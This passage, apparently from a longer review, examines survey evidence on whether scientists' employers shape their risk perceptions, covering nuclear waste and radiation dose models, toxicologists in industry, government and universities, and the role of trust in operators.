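Jenkins-Smith and colleagues used regression to find which beliefs went with low ratings. Regression estimates how strongly each factor relates to an outcome while holding the other factors constant. Their model accounted for 54% of the variation in the scientists' ratings of waste storage and transport. The two strongest predictors were whether a scientist thought the only solution was to stop producing waste, and whether they thought existing technology could reduce the risks to acceptable levels. Both questions nearly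 repeat the rating question, so the 54% overstates how much the model explains. Among the weaker predictors, trust in spokespersons for nuclear plants and older age were both associated with seeing less risk.

The model did not include employer, field or sex. Barke and Jenkins-Smith dealt with field in their 1993 article, then examined sex differences with the psychologist Paul Slovic in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), which covers members of the same association's biological and physical science sections in the same two states. Men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did. Surveys of the public had shown the same difference, and one explanation was that women had less scientific training. Among these scientists, neither training nor attitudes to nature, technology and the ethics of risk could explain the difference.

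The effects of sex and field were additive. For example, if women saw 0.3 points more risk than men in the same field, and life scientists saw 0.4 points more than physicists of the same sex, a female biologist would see 0.7 points more than a male physicist.

Sex could therefore explain part of the employer gap if universities employed a higher share of women than laboratories did, but probably only a small part. When the researchers surveyed national laboratory staff and members of a campaigning group of scientists a few years later, 84% of the laboratory staff were men, compared with 80% of the group's members. Even if women rated a hazard a full point riskier than men did, this difference in the share of men would change the gap between the two groups' average ratings by only 0.04 points. Universities may have had a higher share of women than the campaigning group, especially in biology,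 but the share would have to be far higher to produce a sizable gap.

In that later survey, the laboratory staff were also younger than the campaigning scientists, with an average age of 44 compared with 54. Older scientists saw less risk, so if laboratory staff were also younger than university scientists in 1990, the age difference made the gap between employers look smaller than it was.

Field was much less evenly spread across the groups. Nearly half of the laboratory staff were engineers and 4% were life scientists, compared with 11% and 29% of the campaigning group. A comparison of the two that ignored field would mostly have compared engineers with life scientists. The main strength of the study is therefore Barke and Jenkins-Smith's finding that employer mattered independently of field.

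### Laboratory staff and the Union of Concerned Scientists

In *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms*, Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke (2007) asked whether scientists on opposite sides of the nuclear debate choose different assumptions when they recommend safety standards. Their working paper, *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006), describes the survey in detail. The retelling of the 1993 study probably comes from this later survey, which did single out laboratory staff. However, it compared them with members of an advocacy organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, rather than with academics. The organization has criticized nuclear programs since its creation in 1969.

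The answers were more than a decade old by 2007. The samples match those in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*, a report by Jenkins-Smith, Barke and Herron (1994) whose survey ran from June 1993 to March 1994. That survey included 1,155 members of the union and 1,226 staff from Sandia, Los Alamos and two national laboratories that do not normally work on weapons. Barke and colleagues kept only people with a master's degree or doctorate, 865 from the union and 872 from the laboratories. Sandia paid for this survey as well.

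Barke and colleagues asked how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. The possible answers included the threshold and linear models, which Lynn had asked about for chemicals, and a supralinear model, in which small doses do more harm than the linear, or proportional, model implies. The choice of model greatly affects costs. They cite an official American estimate that the cost of a planned waste repository in Nevada would rise from $35 billion to more than $1 trillion if regulators cut the permitted dose from 100 to less than 10 millirem a year. The Department of Energy, which owned the laboratories, was responsible for such projects.

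The scientists first chose the model they thought most likely to be correct, then the one they thought regulators should assume when setting safety standards.

| Share choosing each model | Laboratories: most likely correct | Union: most likely correct | Laboratories: for safety standards | Union: for safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 47.7% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Proportional, no threshold | 12.0% | 21.1% | 43.2% | 36.2% |
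| Supralinear | 2.6% | 9.8% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 12.3% |

On the scientific question, the groups were 22 points apart, with laboratory staff more likely to favor the model that implies the least danger. The gap is smaller than one might expect between weapons laboratories and an organization known for opposing them, and the threshold model was the most popular choice in both groups. The comparison can't show how working at a laboratory affects beliefs. People join the union because they agree with it, so its members are selected by opinion, and they could have worked for any kind of employer. Barke and colleagues expected selection, peer influence and organizational interests all to play a part.

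Both groups were more cautious in recommending policy than in judging the science. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53% of laboratory staff and 50% of union members recommended a standard that assumed more danger than they thought likely. Fewer than 1% in either group recommended one that assumed less. The 1990 survey showed a weaker form of the same tendency. About 80% of the scientists in that survey said they were likely to change their minds if a neutral source told them the risks of nuclear waste were greater than they had believed, compared with 74% if the source told them the risks were smaller. One scientist wrote in the margin that overestimating a risk is a less serious mistake than underestimating it.

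Despite the similar percentages, union members were twice as likely as laboratory staff to recommend the supralinear model for safety standards. The union had more people who already believed that model, and they had no more cautious model to move to.

Barke and colleagues then looked for what predicted the move toward caution. Among scientists who believed in a threshold, the odds of recommending the supralinear standard rose by 35% with each extra point on a seven-point index of egalitarian views, such as support for shifting taxes onto corporations and the rich. The odds were lower among those who accepted imposing risks on people for society's benefit and those who wanted experts to make decisions about technology. With these values held constant, belonging to the union or to a laboratory had no detectable relationship with this move.

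Affiliation may still matter, because this result concerns only the step from belief to recommendation and doesn't explain the 22-point gap in belief. The two groups also held very different values: laboratory staff averaged 3.0 on the egalitarian index and union members 4.5. Holding values constant may therefore have removed part of the effect of affiliation. All the factors together accounted for only about 17% of the variation in who moved toward caution.

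In 2005 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the research on low doses and concluded that the evidence for the proportional model had become stronger, though uncertainties remained. By that standard, most of the scientists who gave an opinion in 1993 and 1994 chose the less well supported model, and the laboratory staff did so more often. This is a weak test of accuracy because the question described the threshold option as a quadratic relationship in which effects are "minimal" below some threshold. A scientist who believed that small doses do a little harm, but not in proportion, could have chosen it too.

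## Toxicologists in industry, government and universities, 1988 to 2024

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. Some work for companies that make pesticides and drugs, some for the agencies that regulate those companies, and some at universities. Because they share a profession and rely on the same kinds of experiments, differences in risk perception between these groups are harder to attribute to differences of field than they were in the nuclear waste survey. Starting in 1988, the psychologist Paul Slovic, the toxicologist Torbjörn Malmfors and several colleagues asked members of toxicology societies in the United States, Canada and Britain many of the same questions.

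### Whether cancer in animals means cancer in humans

Laboratories test whether a chemical causes cancer by exposing rats and mice to it for two years, usually at doses far above those people encounter. Toxicologists then have to decide what a tumor in a rat implies for humans. Slovic's group asked whether a study's finding that a chemical causes cancer in animals means "we can be reasonably sure the chemical will cause cancer in humans". They also asked whether, in general, an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

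| Share who agreed | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: United States, 1988 | 22% | 53% | 49% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: Canada, 1993 | 42% | 56% | 58% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: Britain, 1994 | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| Animals reliably predict human reactions: Canada, 1993 | 68% | 68% | 72% |
| Animals reliably predict human reactions: Britain, 1994 | 52% | 50% | 37% |

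*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992), the first study in the series, surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, and were less than half as likely to agree with the survey's statement about cancer. That gap of nearly 30 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 170 people in three groups. A shortened version, also titled *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic), gives neither a response rate nor a funder.

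*Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports a survey sent in March 1993 to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, of whom 150 (31%) replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), reports one sent in January 1994 to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, of whom 312 (36%) replied. These response rates are about half that of the nuclear waste survey. If toxicologists who worried about chemicals were more likely to reply, and this effect was stronger at universities than in companies, the surveys would overstate the difference in risk perception between university and company toxicologists.

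The gap between universities and industry on the cancer question was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Slovic and colleagues wrote of the British results that industry toxicologists were "much more likely than others" to disagree, but the numbers don't support this. The published British percentages fit groups of 118 people in industry, 54 in government and 84 at universities. If employer made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between industry and everyone else in nearly one survey in five. The Canadian percentages fit groups of only 38, 39 and 60, and the equivalent probability is about one in ten. Combining the British and Canadian surveys gives a gap of about 10 points, which is just significant at the 5% level. This rough calculation counts only who agreed, and a test that also used how strongly people agreed might give a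 firmer result.

The toxicologist's country mattered at least as much as the employer. Overall, 51% of the Canadians and 35% of the British agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in humans, a difference of 16 points. British university toxicologists were slightly less likely to agree than Canadian industry toxicologists were. Chemical industry influence is not a plausible explanation for that result, which is a reason for caution in using it to explain a gap of similar size between employers.

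### Trusting a test until it finds cancer

In Britain, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general more than academics did, but trusted them less than academics did when a test had found cancer. Industry toxicologists' agreement fell by 22 points between the general question and the cancer question, while academics' agreement barely changed. In Canada, agreement fell by 26 points among industry toxicologists and 13 among academics. Neil and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the American survey. This looks like special pleading, as if company toxicologists trust animal tests when the results favor a product but doubt them when they don't.

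However, both answers can be right. Suppose 10 of every 100 chemicals cause cancer in people, and an animal test correctly flags 9 of those 10 but also flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The test classifies 81 of the 100 chemicals correctly, so someone could fairly call it a reliable predictor. But only 9 of the 27 chemicals it flags cause cancer in people. A toxicologist who knew this would agree with the general statement and disagree with the one about cancer.

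In Britain, 86% of toxicologists agreed that animal tests overestimate human risk because some tumors result from effects that occur only at high doses. Government toxicologists, who had no product to defend, also became more skeptical when a test had found cancer, by 15 points in Britain and 12 in Canada. Industry toxicologists may have made the distinction more sharply because they had more experience of testing, because it suited their employers, or both.

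### Ratings of everyday hazards

The British survey also asked toxicologists to rate the health risk of 29 hazards to the average exposed citizen as almost none, slight, moderate or high. Academics gave the highest ratings for most hazards. They were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to choose "moderate" or "high" for six hazards: prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution in the workplace, alcoholic drinks, suntanning and nuclear reactors. Industry toxicologists were not 15 points more likely than academic or government toxicologists to choose those ratings for any hazard.

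Three of those hazards are closely related to the business of a drug or chemical company. A toxicologist at such a company may know more about how safe its drugs and factories are, or may be more willing to assume they are safe. Neither explanation works well for suntanning. A general difference in outlook is more likely there, as with the ozone layer in the nuclear waste survey.

Sex explains only a little of this difference. Women were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards as moderate or high, and they made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry group. Even if women had been 25 percentage points more likely than men to give a hazard one of those ratings, their larger share among academics would have produced a gap of less than 4 points between the two groups. Men and women gave similar ratings for chemical pollution in the workplace, so sex cannot account for the gap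 on that hazard.

Differences in the toxicologists' work are harder to rule out as a cause. In both Canada and Britain, academics did more research and had less experience with risk assessment, while industry toxicologists did more testing. The researchers concluded that affiliation effects exist but that it would take a study designed to separate their causes. The American data may still allow a partial attempt. Slovic (2006), in *Intuitive Toxicology [United States]*, archived the 1988 answers with each toxicologist's employer, age, sex, highest degree, field of study and position, so someone could check how much of the 27-point gap remains after controlling for the characteristics other than employer.

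Government toxicologists did not consistently side with academics or with industry toxicologists. On the cancer question, American and Canadian government toxicologists answered like academics. In Britain, they were over 15 points less likely than academics to see moderate or high risk in nuclear reactors, nuclear waste, outdoor air pollution and pesticides in food. But they were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to see such risk in prescription drugs, workplace chemicals and suntanning. These results do not fit a simple rule that perceived risk falls as people get closer to industry.

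Canada's health department paid for the Canadian survey, with extra support from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. The foundation also paid for the British survey. Industry sponsorship therefore does not explain the toxicologists' generally relaxed answers in either country.

### How far toxicologists were from the public

On the cancer question, 82% of the Canadian public agreed, compared with 51% of the toxicologists. This 31-point gap was about twice the gap between university and industry toxicologists. University toxicologists, at 58%, were closer to industry toxicologists than to the public.

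A test that had found cancer made the public more confident in animal evidence, the opposite of its effect on toxicologists. In general, 60% of the public thought that animals predict human reactions, slightly fewer than among toxicologists. The comparison is reasonably fair because both groups answered questions with the same wording, although the public answered by telephone and the toxicologists by mail a year later.

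On some other questions, toxicologists agreed so widely that answers can't have differed much between employers. Only 3% of the British toxicologists, about nine people, disagreed that chemicals had improved our health more than they had harmed it. If all nine had worked at universities, they would still have been only 11% of the academics. In Canada, seven of the 150 toxicologists thought that chemicals are either safe or dangerous with nothing in between. Industry and academic toxicologists evidently both accepted the basic principle of toxicology that harm depends on the dose.

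Toxicologists were much more likely than the public to recognize that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. More than 80% of Canadian toxicologists and 91% of British ones recognized this, compared with fewer than half of Portland residents and fewer than a quarter of a national sample in the American research. The gap was similarly wide on whether natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones. In Canada, 56% of the public thought so, but only 9% of toxicologists did.

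Lynn had found a large gap between industry and government scientists when she asked whether carcinogens in general have a threshold dose. The British questionnaire asked separately about genotoxic carcinogens, which damage DNA, and those that cause cancer in other ways. Among toxicologists, 32% believed in a threshold for the first kind and 76% for the second. Part of Lynn's gap could therefore have come from industry and government scientists having different chemicals in mind. A breakdown of these answers by employer would have helped to test this, but Slovic and colleagues do not give one.

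### The views of company managers

Toxicologists do not decide whether a company sells a chemical. For *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) gave a similar survey to 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company. The managers judged most chemical risks to be quite small. They saw less risk than members of the British Toxicology Society did, and far less than the Canadian public. Their views were close to those of toxicologists in industry and government, and unlike those of academics.

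At NASA, managers' estimates of the danger had been hundreds of times lower than engineers'. Mertz and colleagues found no such gap between managers and industry toxicologists, although they used rating scales, which measure such a gap less precisely than probabilities do. The managers may have listened to their toxicologists, both groups may have absorbed the same company outlook, or the industry may attract people who are relaxed about chemicals to both kinds of job. The resemblance to government toxicologists makes pay alone a less likely explanation. But 19 people from one company are too few to say much about managers in general, and a company that agrees to such a survey may not be typical.

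### Whether "bias" is the right word

Neil and colleagues called the American result an "affiliation bias" and found it disturbing because it feeds public distrust. In the Canadian article, Slovic and colleagues kept that phrase for the American finding but used "affiliation effects" for their own data. In the British paper, they used "effect" for all three countries. They did not explain the change, but "effect" is easier to defend.

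In statistics, a bias is a systematic departure from the true value. Showing that industry toxicologists were biased in this sense would require knowing how many animal carcinogens also cause cancer in humans at the doses people encounter, which nobody knew. If few do, the industry toxicologists were closer to the truth and the academics were biased.

"Bias" can also mean that a judgment was influenced by something that should not matter. This kind of bias can be shown without knowing the correct answer, and the randomized experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists found it. The toxicologists, however, had chosen their employers and had seen different evidence in their work. A gap between their judgments may still reflect an improper influence on some of them, but it doesn't show which ones. University scientists also have interests, since a hazard that turns out to be serious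 can bring them grants and attention.

In both the Canadian and British surveys, the toxicologists read the same one-page summary of four animal studies of "Chemical B", an industrial chemical called bromoethane whose name the researchers withheld. They judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program, which had run the studies, had already classified each one. This exercise allowed a fairer test because everyone had the same evidence and their answers could be compared with an official one, although the panel's answer was itself a judgment.

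The toxicologists disagreed with each other and with the panel. Only eight people in each country matched the panel on all four studies. In Britain, 71% agreed with the panel that there was clear evidence in female mice. For male mice, the panel had found the evidence equivocal, but 64% saw stronger evidence, rating it "clear" or "some". Their skepticism in the rest of the survey was mostly about applying animal results to people. The charge of bias would be much stronger if industry toxicologists had consistently seen weaker evidence than academics in this identical summary, but neither paper reports these judgments by employer.

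In the Canadian paper, Slovic and colleagues looked for other predictors of seeing cancer across the four studies. Employer was not among the four factors that stood out, which were rating a second chemical as high-risk, seeing high risk in nuclear power plants, being a woman, and disagreeing that people in authority tend to abuse their power. Together they accounted for about 16% of the variation in the judgments, so most of the disagreement had other sources. The finding about authority is odd because toxicologists who gave higher risk ratings in general were more likely to distrust authority. According to the abstract, affiliation, sex and worldview (a person's general outlook on society) were all associated with technical judgments. That is true, but the support for affiliation comes from the question about animals and humans, not from these readings of data.

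In his 1999 article *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic drew a broader conclusion from findings like these. He argued that danger is real but risk is socially constructed, and that assessing risk always mixes science with judgment and with psychological, social and political factors. On this view, there is no neutral group to compare industry scientists with. The surveys fit his point that values matter most at the limits of expertise, since toxicologists largely agreed about dose but disagreed about what a rat's tumor means for a person. But his argument works better for questions such as how much risk is acceptable than for whether bromoethane causes cancer in people. That question has an answer, even if nobody has found it, and one group of toxicologists may be closer to it than another.

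### Surveys since 2008

The clearest later comparison by employer comes from a survey about hormesis, the idea that a substance can have opposite effects at low and high doses, so a little poison may be harmless or even beneficial. In August 2008, Jones invited the members of the US Society of Toxicology and the Society for Risk Analysis to take the survey, reported in *What Toxicologists and Risk Assessors Think About Hormesis* (2010). Of about 9,400 people with working addresses, 1,463 (16%) answered. Jones ran the survey for a doctorate under Edward Calabrese, a leading hormesis researcher. People with strong opinions on hormesis may have been more likely to reply.

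Among those who had ever worked in industry, 62% agreed that regulators should change their risk assessment procedures to capture the possible benefits of low doses, compared with 56% of those who had not. This difference was no longer statistically significant when Jones controlled for education, specialty, political views and having worked for a regulator. Political views were a better predictor, with 67% of conservatives and 53% of liberals agreeing. However, the industry group would include a professor who had left a chemical company decades earlier.

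The larger gap was between regulators and everyone else. Among people who had worked for a government regulatory agency, 49% agreed, compared with 61% of the rest, and the difference remained after the same adjustments. Of the 59 people whose only employer had been the Environmental Protection Agency, 32% agreed. They may have known best how hard such a rule would be to apply, or have been defending procedures their own agency had written.

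Among respondents with industry experience, 47% said there was enough evidence that hormesis occurs widely, compared with 49% of those without it. People who had worked for drug companies were less convinced than others (37% compared with 50%), so one branch of industry held the less reassuring view. Among respondents who commonly saw hormesis in their own studies, 79% thought it was a general phenomenon, compared with 48% overall. This suggests that what people see at work can influence their views more than their employer does, although someone who believes in hormesis may also be quicker to see it in the data.

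A few months later, the Statistical Assessment Service (STATS) and a center at George Mason University emailed a survey to 3,562 full members of the Society of Toxicology. Robert Lichter, who had studied elite views of nuclear power with Rothman, was also behind this survey, and the Stuart Family Foundation paid for it. The survey drew 1,136 responses (32%), and STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) covers the 937 members who answered every question. About a third thought food additives were a significant health risk, and 55% thought pesticides were. Only 9% rated current exposure to bisphenol A, a chemical in hard plastics, as high-risk, while 89% rated smoking that way.

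Among these toxicologists, 57% of those who gave an opinion said that the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, understated the risks, and 96% said that Greenpeace overstated them. STATS reported its results only for the membership as a whole, so they don't show whether the employer gap had persisted. A large gap was possible on pesticides, where members split almost evenly, but not on Teflon coatings, which only 3% called high-risk.

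In the most recent study, *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) surveyed the German-speaking public in Switzerland and European specialists who assess risks to human health. The two online surveys asked about tests on animals, tests on cells and computer predictions. The researchers found that, besides scientific and regulatory barriers, the specialists' sense of greater uncertainty could slow the move away from animal tests. The abstract compares specialists with the public but does not report any difference by employer. None of these later surveys has published answers to the same cancer question by employer, so it is unknown whether the employer gap that Kraus and colleagues found in 1988 has persisted, shrunk or disappeared since the British survey of 1994.

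## Trust in the operator as an explanation, 1991 to 2021

A toxicologist at a chemical company may rate its products as safe partly because she trusts the colleagues who test them. Trust can explain an affiliation effect only if employees trust the operator more than outside experts do and that trust lowers the risk they perceive. Most of the evidence on whether trust lowers perceived risk comes from surveys of the public, many of them about nuclear waste.

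### Distrust and the Nevada repository

In the late 1980s the US Department of Energy wanted to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and most Nevadans opposed the plan. *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste*, a 1991 report by Flynn, Mertz and colleagues, examined why, using telephone interviews from autumn 1989. Of the 677 people sampled, 500 (74%) completed an interview, but the analysis could use only the 291 who had answered every relevant question. Nevada's government, which was fighting the repository, commissioned the study, and the Department of Energy paid for it through a grant.

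Interviewers asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the department to do what was right about the repository. The 291 respondents gave an average rating of 4.3, and 18% gave a zero. They also said whether they thought the department's studies were objective and whether it would promptly disclose accidents. The researchers measured perceived risk with six questions about the likelihood of accidents. They also asked people for the first image that came to mind at the words "underground nuclear waste repository" and had them rate that image from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive).

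Flynn and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates how attitudes influence one another, using several questions to measure each attitude. The coefficient from trust to perceived risk was −0.82, so a person one standard deviation higher in trust would see 0.82 standard deviations less risk. Once the model accounted for perceived risk, trust had no detectable direct influence on opposition to the repository. Expected jobs and public revenue made almost no difference either. *Trust as a Determinant of Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository* (Flynn, Burns and colleagues, 1992), the journal article that followed, concluded that trust directly influences perceived risk.

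The correlation is so strong partly because the model corrects for noise in people's answers. If half of the variation in each set of answers were noise, a true correlation of −0.82 would appear in the raw answers as only −0.41. The two attitudes also had a long shared history in this dispute. *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) traced the distrust to the mishandling of waste at nuclear weapons plants, but the fear to images of dread that go back to the discovery of radioactivity. On that account, residents would have been afraid even if the department had had a clean record.

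Residents of Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, rated the repository's risks as smaller than other Nevadans did. In a hypothetical vote, they opposed it by 43% to 37%, compared with 69% to 14% across the state. A relatively large share of them had worked at the nuclear test site or a storage site for low-level waste, or knew someone who had, so this looks like an affiliation effect across the county. But the difference need not come from trust, because Nye residents also had more reason to expect jobs and revenue from the repository, and many knew more about nuclear work.

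### Trust among scientists in Colorado and New Mexico

In the 1990 survey that Sandia funded, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked people to imagine that the government had just made a controversial decision about chemical and nuclear waste. They then rated how much they would trust statements from each of seven sources on a scale of 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 10 (completely trustworthy).

| Average trust | Scientists | Public | Business | Sierra Club |
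|---|---|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| National laboratory scientists | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| National environmental groups | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Department of Energy | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Nuclear power plants | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Chemical companies | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Scientists trusted nuclear plants no more than the public did, and trusted the Department of Energy less, yet they rated every stage of waste handling as safer. Trust in the operator therefore can't be the main reason scientists saw less risk than the public did. The question asked about "spokespersons" for companies and agencies but "scientists" for laboratories and universities. This wording may have lowered the scores for operators, since an engineer may distrust her company's press office but trust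 its maintenance crew.

Scientists did have more trust than the public in national laboratory scientists, and less in environmental groups. A rough calculation shows how much those differences could explain. Among the public, each extra point of trust in laboratory scientists went with a rating of waste transport that was 0.06 points safer, and each extra point for nuclear plants with one 0.07 points safer. An extra point for environmental groups went with a rating 0.08 points riskier, and for the Environmental Protection Agency 0.04 points riskier. If trust really had those effects, the differences between scientists and the public would produce a gap of:

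$$1.5\times0.06-0.1\times0.07+0.9\times0.08+0.3\times0.04\approx0.17$$

The actual gap for transport was 0.94 points. Trust accounts for 14% to 18% of the gap between scientists and the public at each of the four stages.

By the same method, trust accounts for just over half of the gap between business people and Sierra Club members. Most of that comes from differences in trust in environmental groups, as expected, since the Sierra Club is one. Trust seems to explain more when people have sorted themselves by opinion than when they differ by training. Scientists with different employers differ in both opinion and training, to an unknown extent.

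Among the public in Colorado and New Mexico, trust in the Department of Energy had no detectable relationship with perceived risk once the analysis controlled for trust in the other sources. In Nevada, this trust was the strongest influence on perceived risk that the researchers found. The difference may be partly statistical, because people who trusted the department also tended to trust nuclear plants and chemical companies, which makes the separate effect of trust in the department hard to detect. The questions also differed. Nevadans rated the danger of one project and their trust in the organization that would run it, whereas people in the other two states rated nuclear waste in general. The two results fit the expectation that trust in an operator matters more for operator risk than for technology risk.

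### Losing trust and regaining it

If employees rate risks low because they trust the operator, an accident or a scandal should raise their ratings. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over hazards arise from distrust rather than public ignorance. He saw this distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust. His research on nuclear energy showed that bad news lowers people's trust in a plant's managers much more than good news raises it.

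Even a calm observer would lose trust in an operator faster than they regained it, so the asymmetry need not be an emotional overreaction. Suppose a careful operator has a 1% chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. An accident multiplies the odds that the operator is careless by ten. A year without an accident divides those odds by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so it would take about 24 accident-free years to offset one accident.

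People's existing views also shape how they respond to news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, covering the nuclear power industry and the food supply. It found that changes in trust depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much people had trusted the industry beforehand. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, describe a continuing debate over whether trust is fragile or lasting.

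An employee who thinks well of her managers may put a leak down to bad luck when a neighbor would call it negligence. But she also hears about minor failures that never reach the newspapers, so she has more reasons to lose trust in them. Eiser and White (2005) write in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* that decades of research suggest people trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. Colleagues are similar almost by definition, so employees could trust their employer more for reasons unrelated to its safety record.

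### Whether knowledge replaces trust

Someone who understands a hazard has less need to rely on the people who manage it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested this idea by asking 91 university students to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each one, and their trust in the authorities responsible for it. Trust was strongly correlated with perceived risk for hazards the students knew little about, but not significantly correlated for hazards they knew well.

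If experts behave in the same way, trust should have little influence on how a toxicologist rates pesticides and would do little to explain differences between employers. That conclusion is uncertain because the study compared well-known hazards with little-known ones, rather than experts with novices, and relied on students' own judgments of how much they knew. With 91 people, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could also have missed a weak link.

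*Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024), which repeated and extended the study, also contradicted the original finding. Further analyses, which were not registered in advance, suggested that the effect of trust depends on personal control rather than knowledge. People who have experienced too little control over a threat may depend more on powerful others to reduce it. If so, a reactor operator who can shut the plant down would need trust less than a clerk in the same building, regardless of how much physics each of them knows.

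The scientists in Colorado and New Mexico also fit the knowledge theory badly. After Jenkins-Smith and colleagues controlled for beliefs about the environment, test scores, age and other factors, trust in nuclear plants still predicted lower perceived risk among the 907 scientists in the analysis, but no link with trust remained among the public. Scientists one standard deviation higher in trust perceived about 0.15 standard deviations less risk (standardized coefficient 0.153). Under the knowledge theory, trust should have mattered less to the scientists, who did much better than the public on the radiation test.

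One possible reason is that a risk rating depends partly on things that scientific knowledge doesn't cover. A physicist can work out how much shielding a container needs, but unless she works for the company that uses it, she has to trust that the company inspects its containers. General expertise may therefore not reduce the importance of trust in an operator, whereas inside knowledge of the operator may replace that trust.

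Trust is usually a weak predictor of perceived risk. Across studies the correlation between them is about −0.3, so trust explains about 9% of the variation in perceived risk. In surveys from 1996, the link was weak in Spain and France and moderate in Britain and Sweden. It was stronger for nuclear risks than for others.

Politicians and members of the public tend to think that technology has many unknown effects, and this belief predicts their perceived risk better than trust does. People can think an agency is honest and competent and still worry about undiscovered dangers. Experts on nuclear waste, by contrast, seem to believe that little in their field remains unknown. Such confidence can be mistaken, as it was for the shuttle, but if employees share it, they could rate a hazard lower than outsiders who trust the company just as much.

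### Two causal diagrams

A correlation between trust and perceived risk doesn't show which one influences the other. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared two accounts using three sets of data on what the British public thought of genetically modified food. In the causal chain account, trust in regulators lowers perceived risk, which makes the food more acceptable:

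$$\text{trust} \longrightarrow \text{perceived risk} \longrightarrow \text{acceptance}$$

In the associationist account, people start with a general attitude for or against the technology. Those who like it trust its regulators and see little danger, and those who dislike it do the reverse:

$$\text{trust} \longleftarrow \text{acceptance} \longrightarrow \text{perceived risk}$$

The two diagrams predict different correlations. Suppose a survey finds a correlation of −0.3 between trust and perceived risk, and −0.6 between perceived risk and acceptance. If the causal chain is right, trust is related to acceptance only through perceived risk, so the correlation between trust and acceptance should be −0.3 × −0.6 = 0.18. If that correlation is 0.5, the causal chain does not fit the data, but the associationist account does, because acceptance fully explains the link between trust and perceived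 risk (0.5 × −0.6 = −0.3).

Poortinga and Pidgeon favored the associationist account for genetically modified food. It holds that trust reflects people's opinion of the technology more than it shapes that opinion, so a campaign to increase trust in regulators would do little to ease concerns.

The Nevada result looks more like the causal chain, because trust had no detectable direct link with opposition once the model accounted for perceived risk. However, the same pattern would appear if perceived risk caused both the distrust and the opposition. Flynn and colleagues assumed, before fitting the model, that trust affects perceived risk and not the reverse, and the model's good fit does not prove that assumption correct.

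The Colorado and New Mexico survey gives some support to the idea that trust and perceived risk have a common cause. Members of the public who thought that humanity was on the brink of environmental disaster saw more risk in nuclear waste. They also had less trust in nuclear plants, laboratory scientists and the Department of Energy, and more in environmental groups. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues concluded that trust and perceived risk could both stem from these beliefs, since the link between the two among the public disappeared when the analysis controlled for them. But the analysis also controlled for whether people thought that existing technology could make waste acceptably safe. Someone might believe this because she trusts the engineers who say so, in which case controlling for it removed part of trust's real influence on perceived risk.

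In a study of European opinion on genetically modified organisms, Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) warned that people may also settle on trust, perceived risk and acceptance at the same time. Siegrist, whose survey of students had supported the importance of trust, later concluded in *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) that its importance varies with the hazard and the group of people. He wrote that most studies in the field are surveys that reveal little about cause, and that researchers should run more experiments.

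A suitable experiment would change trust without changing the technology. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a waste store and tell a random half that its operator had once hidden a leak. If that half rated the store as more dangerous than the other half did, trust would have influenced perceived risk. If they also rated nuclear waste in general as more dangerous, the influence would extend beyond the risk from that operator.

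### Staff at a Finnish nuclear plant

There is much less evidence about employees themselves. For *Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993) surveyed 428 employees of a nuclear power plant, using questions from earlier surveys of the public and of industrial workers. The employees rated nuclear plants as safer than the public did and thought a serious accident less likely. They did not see hazards at work as a sizable problem.

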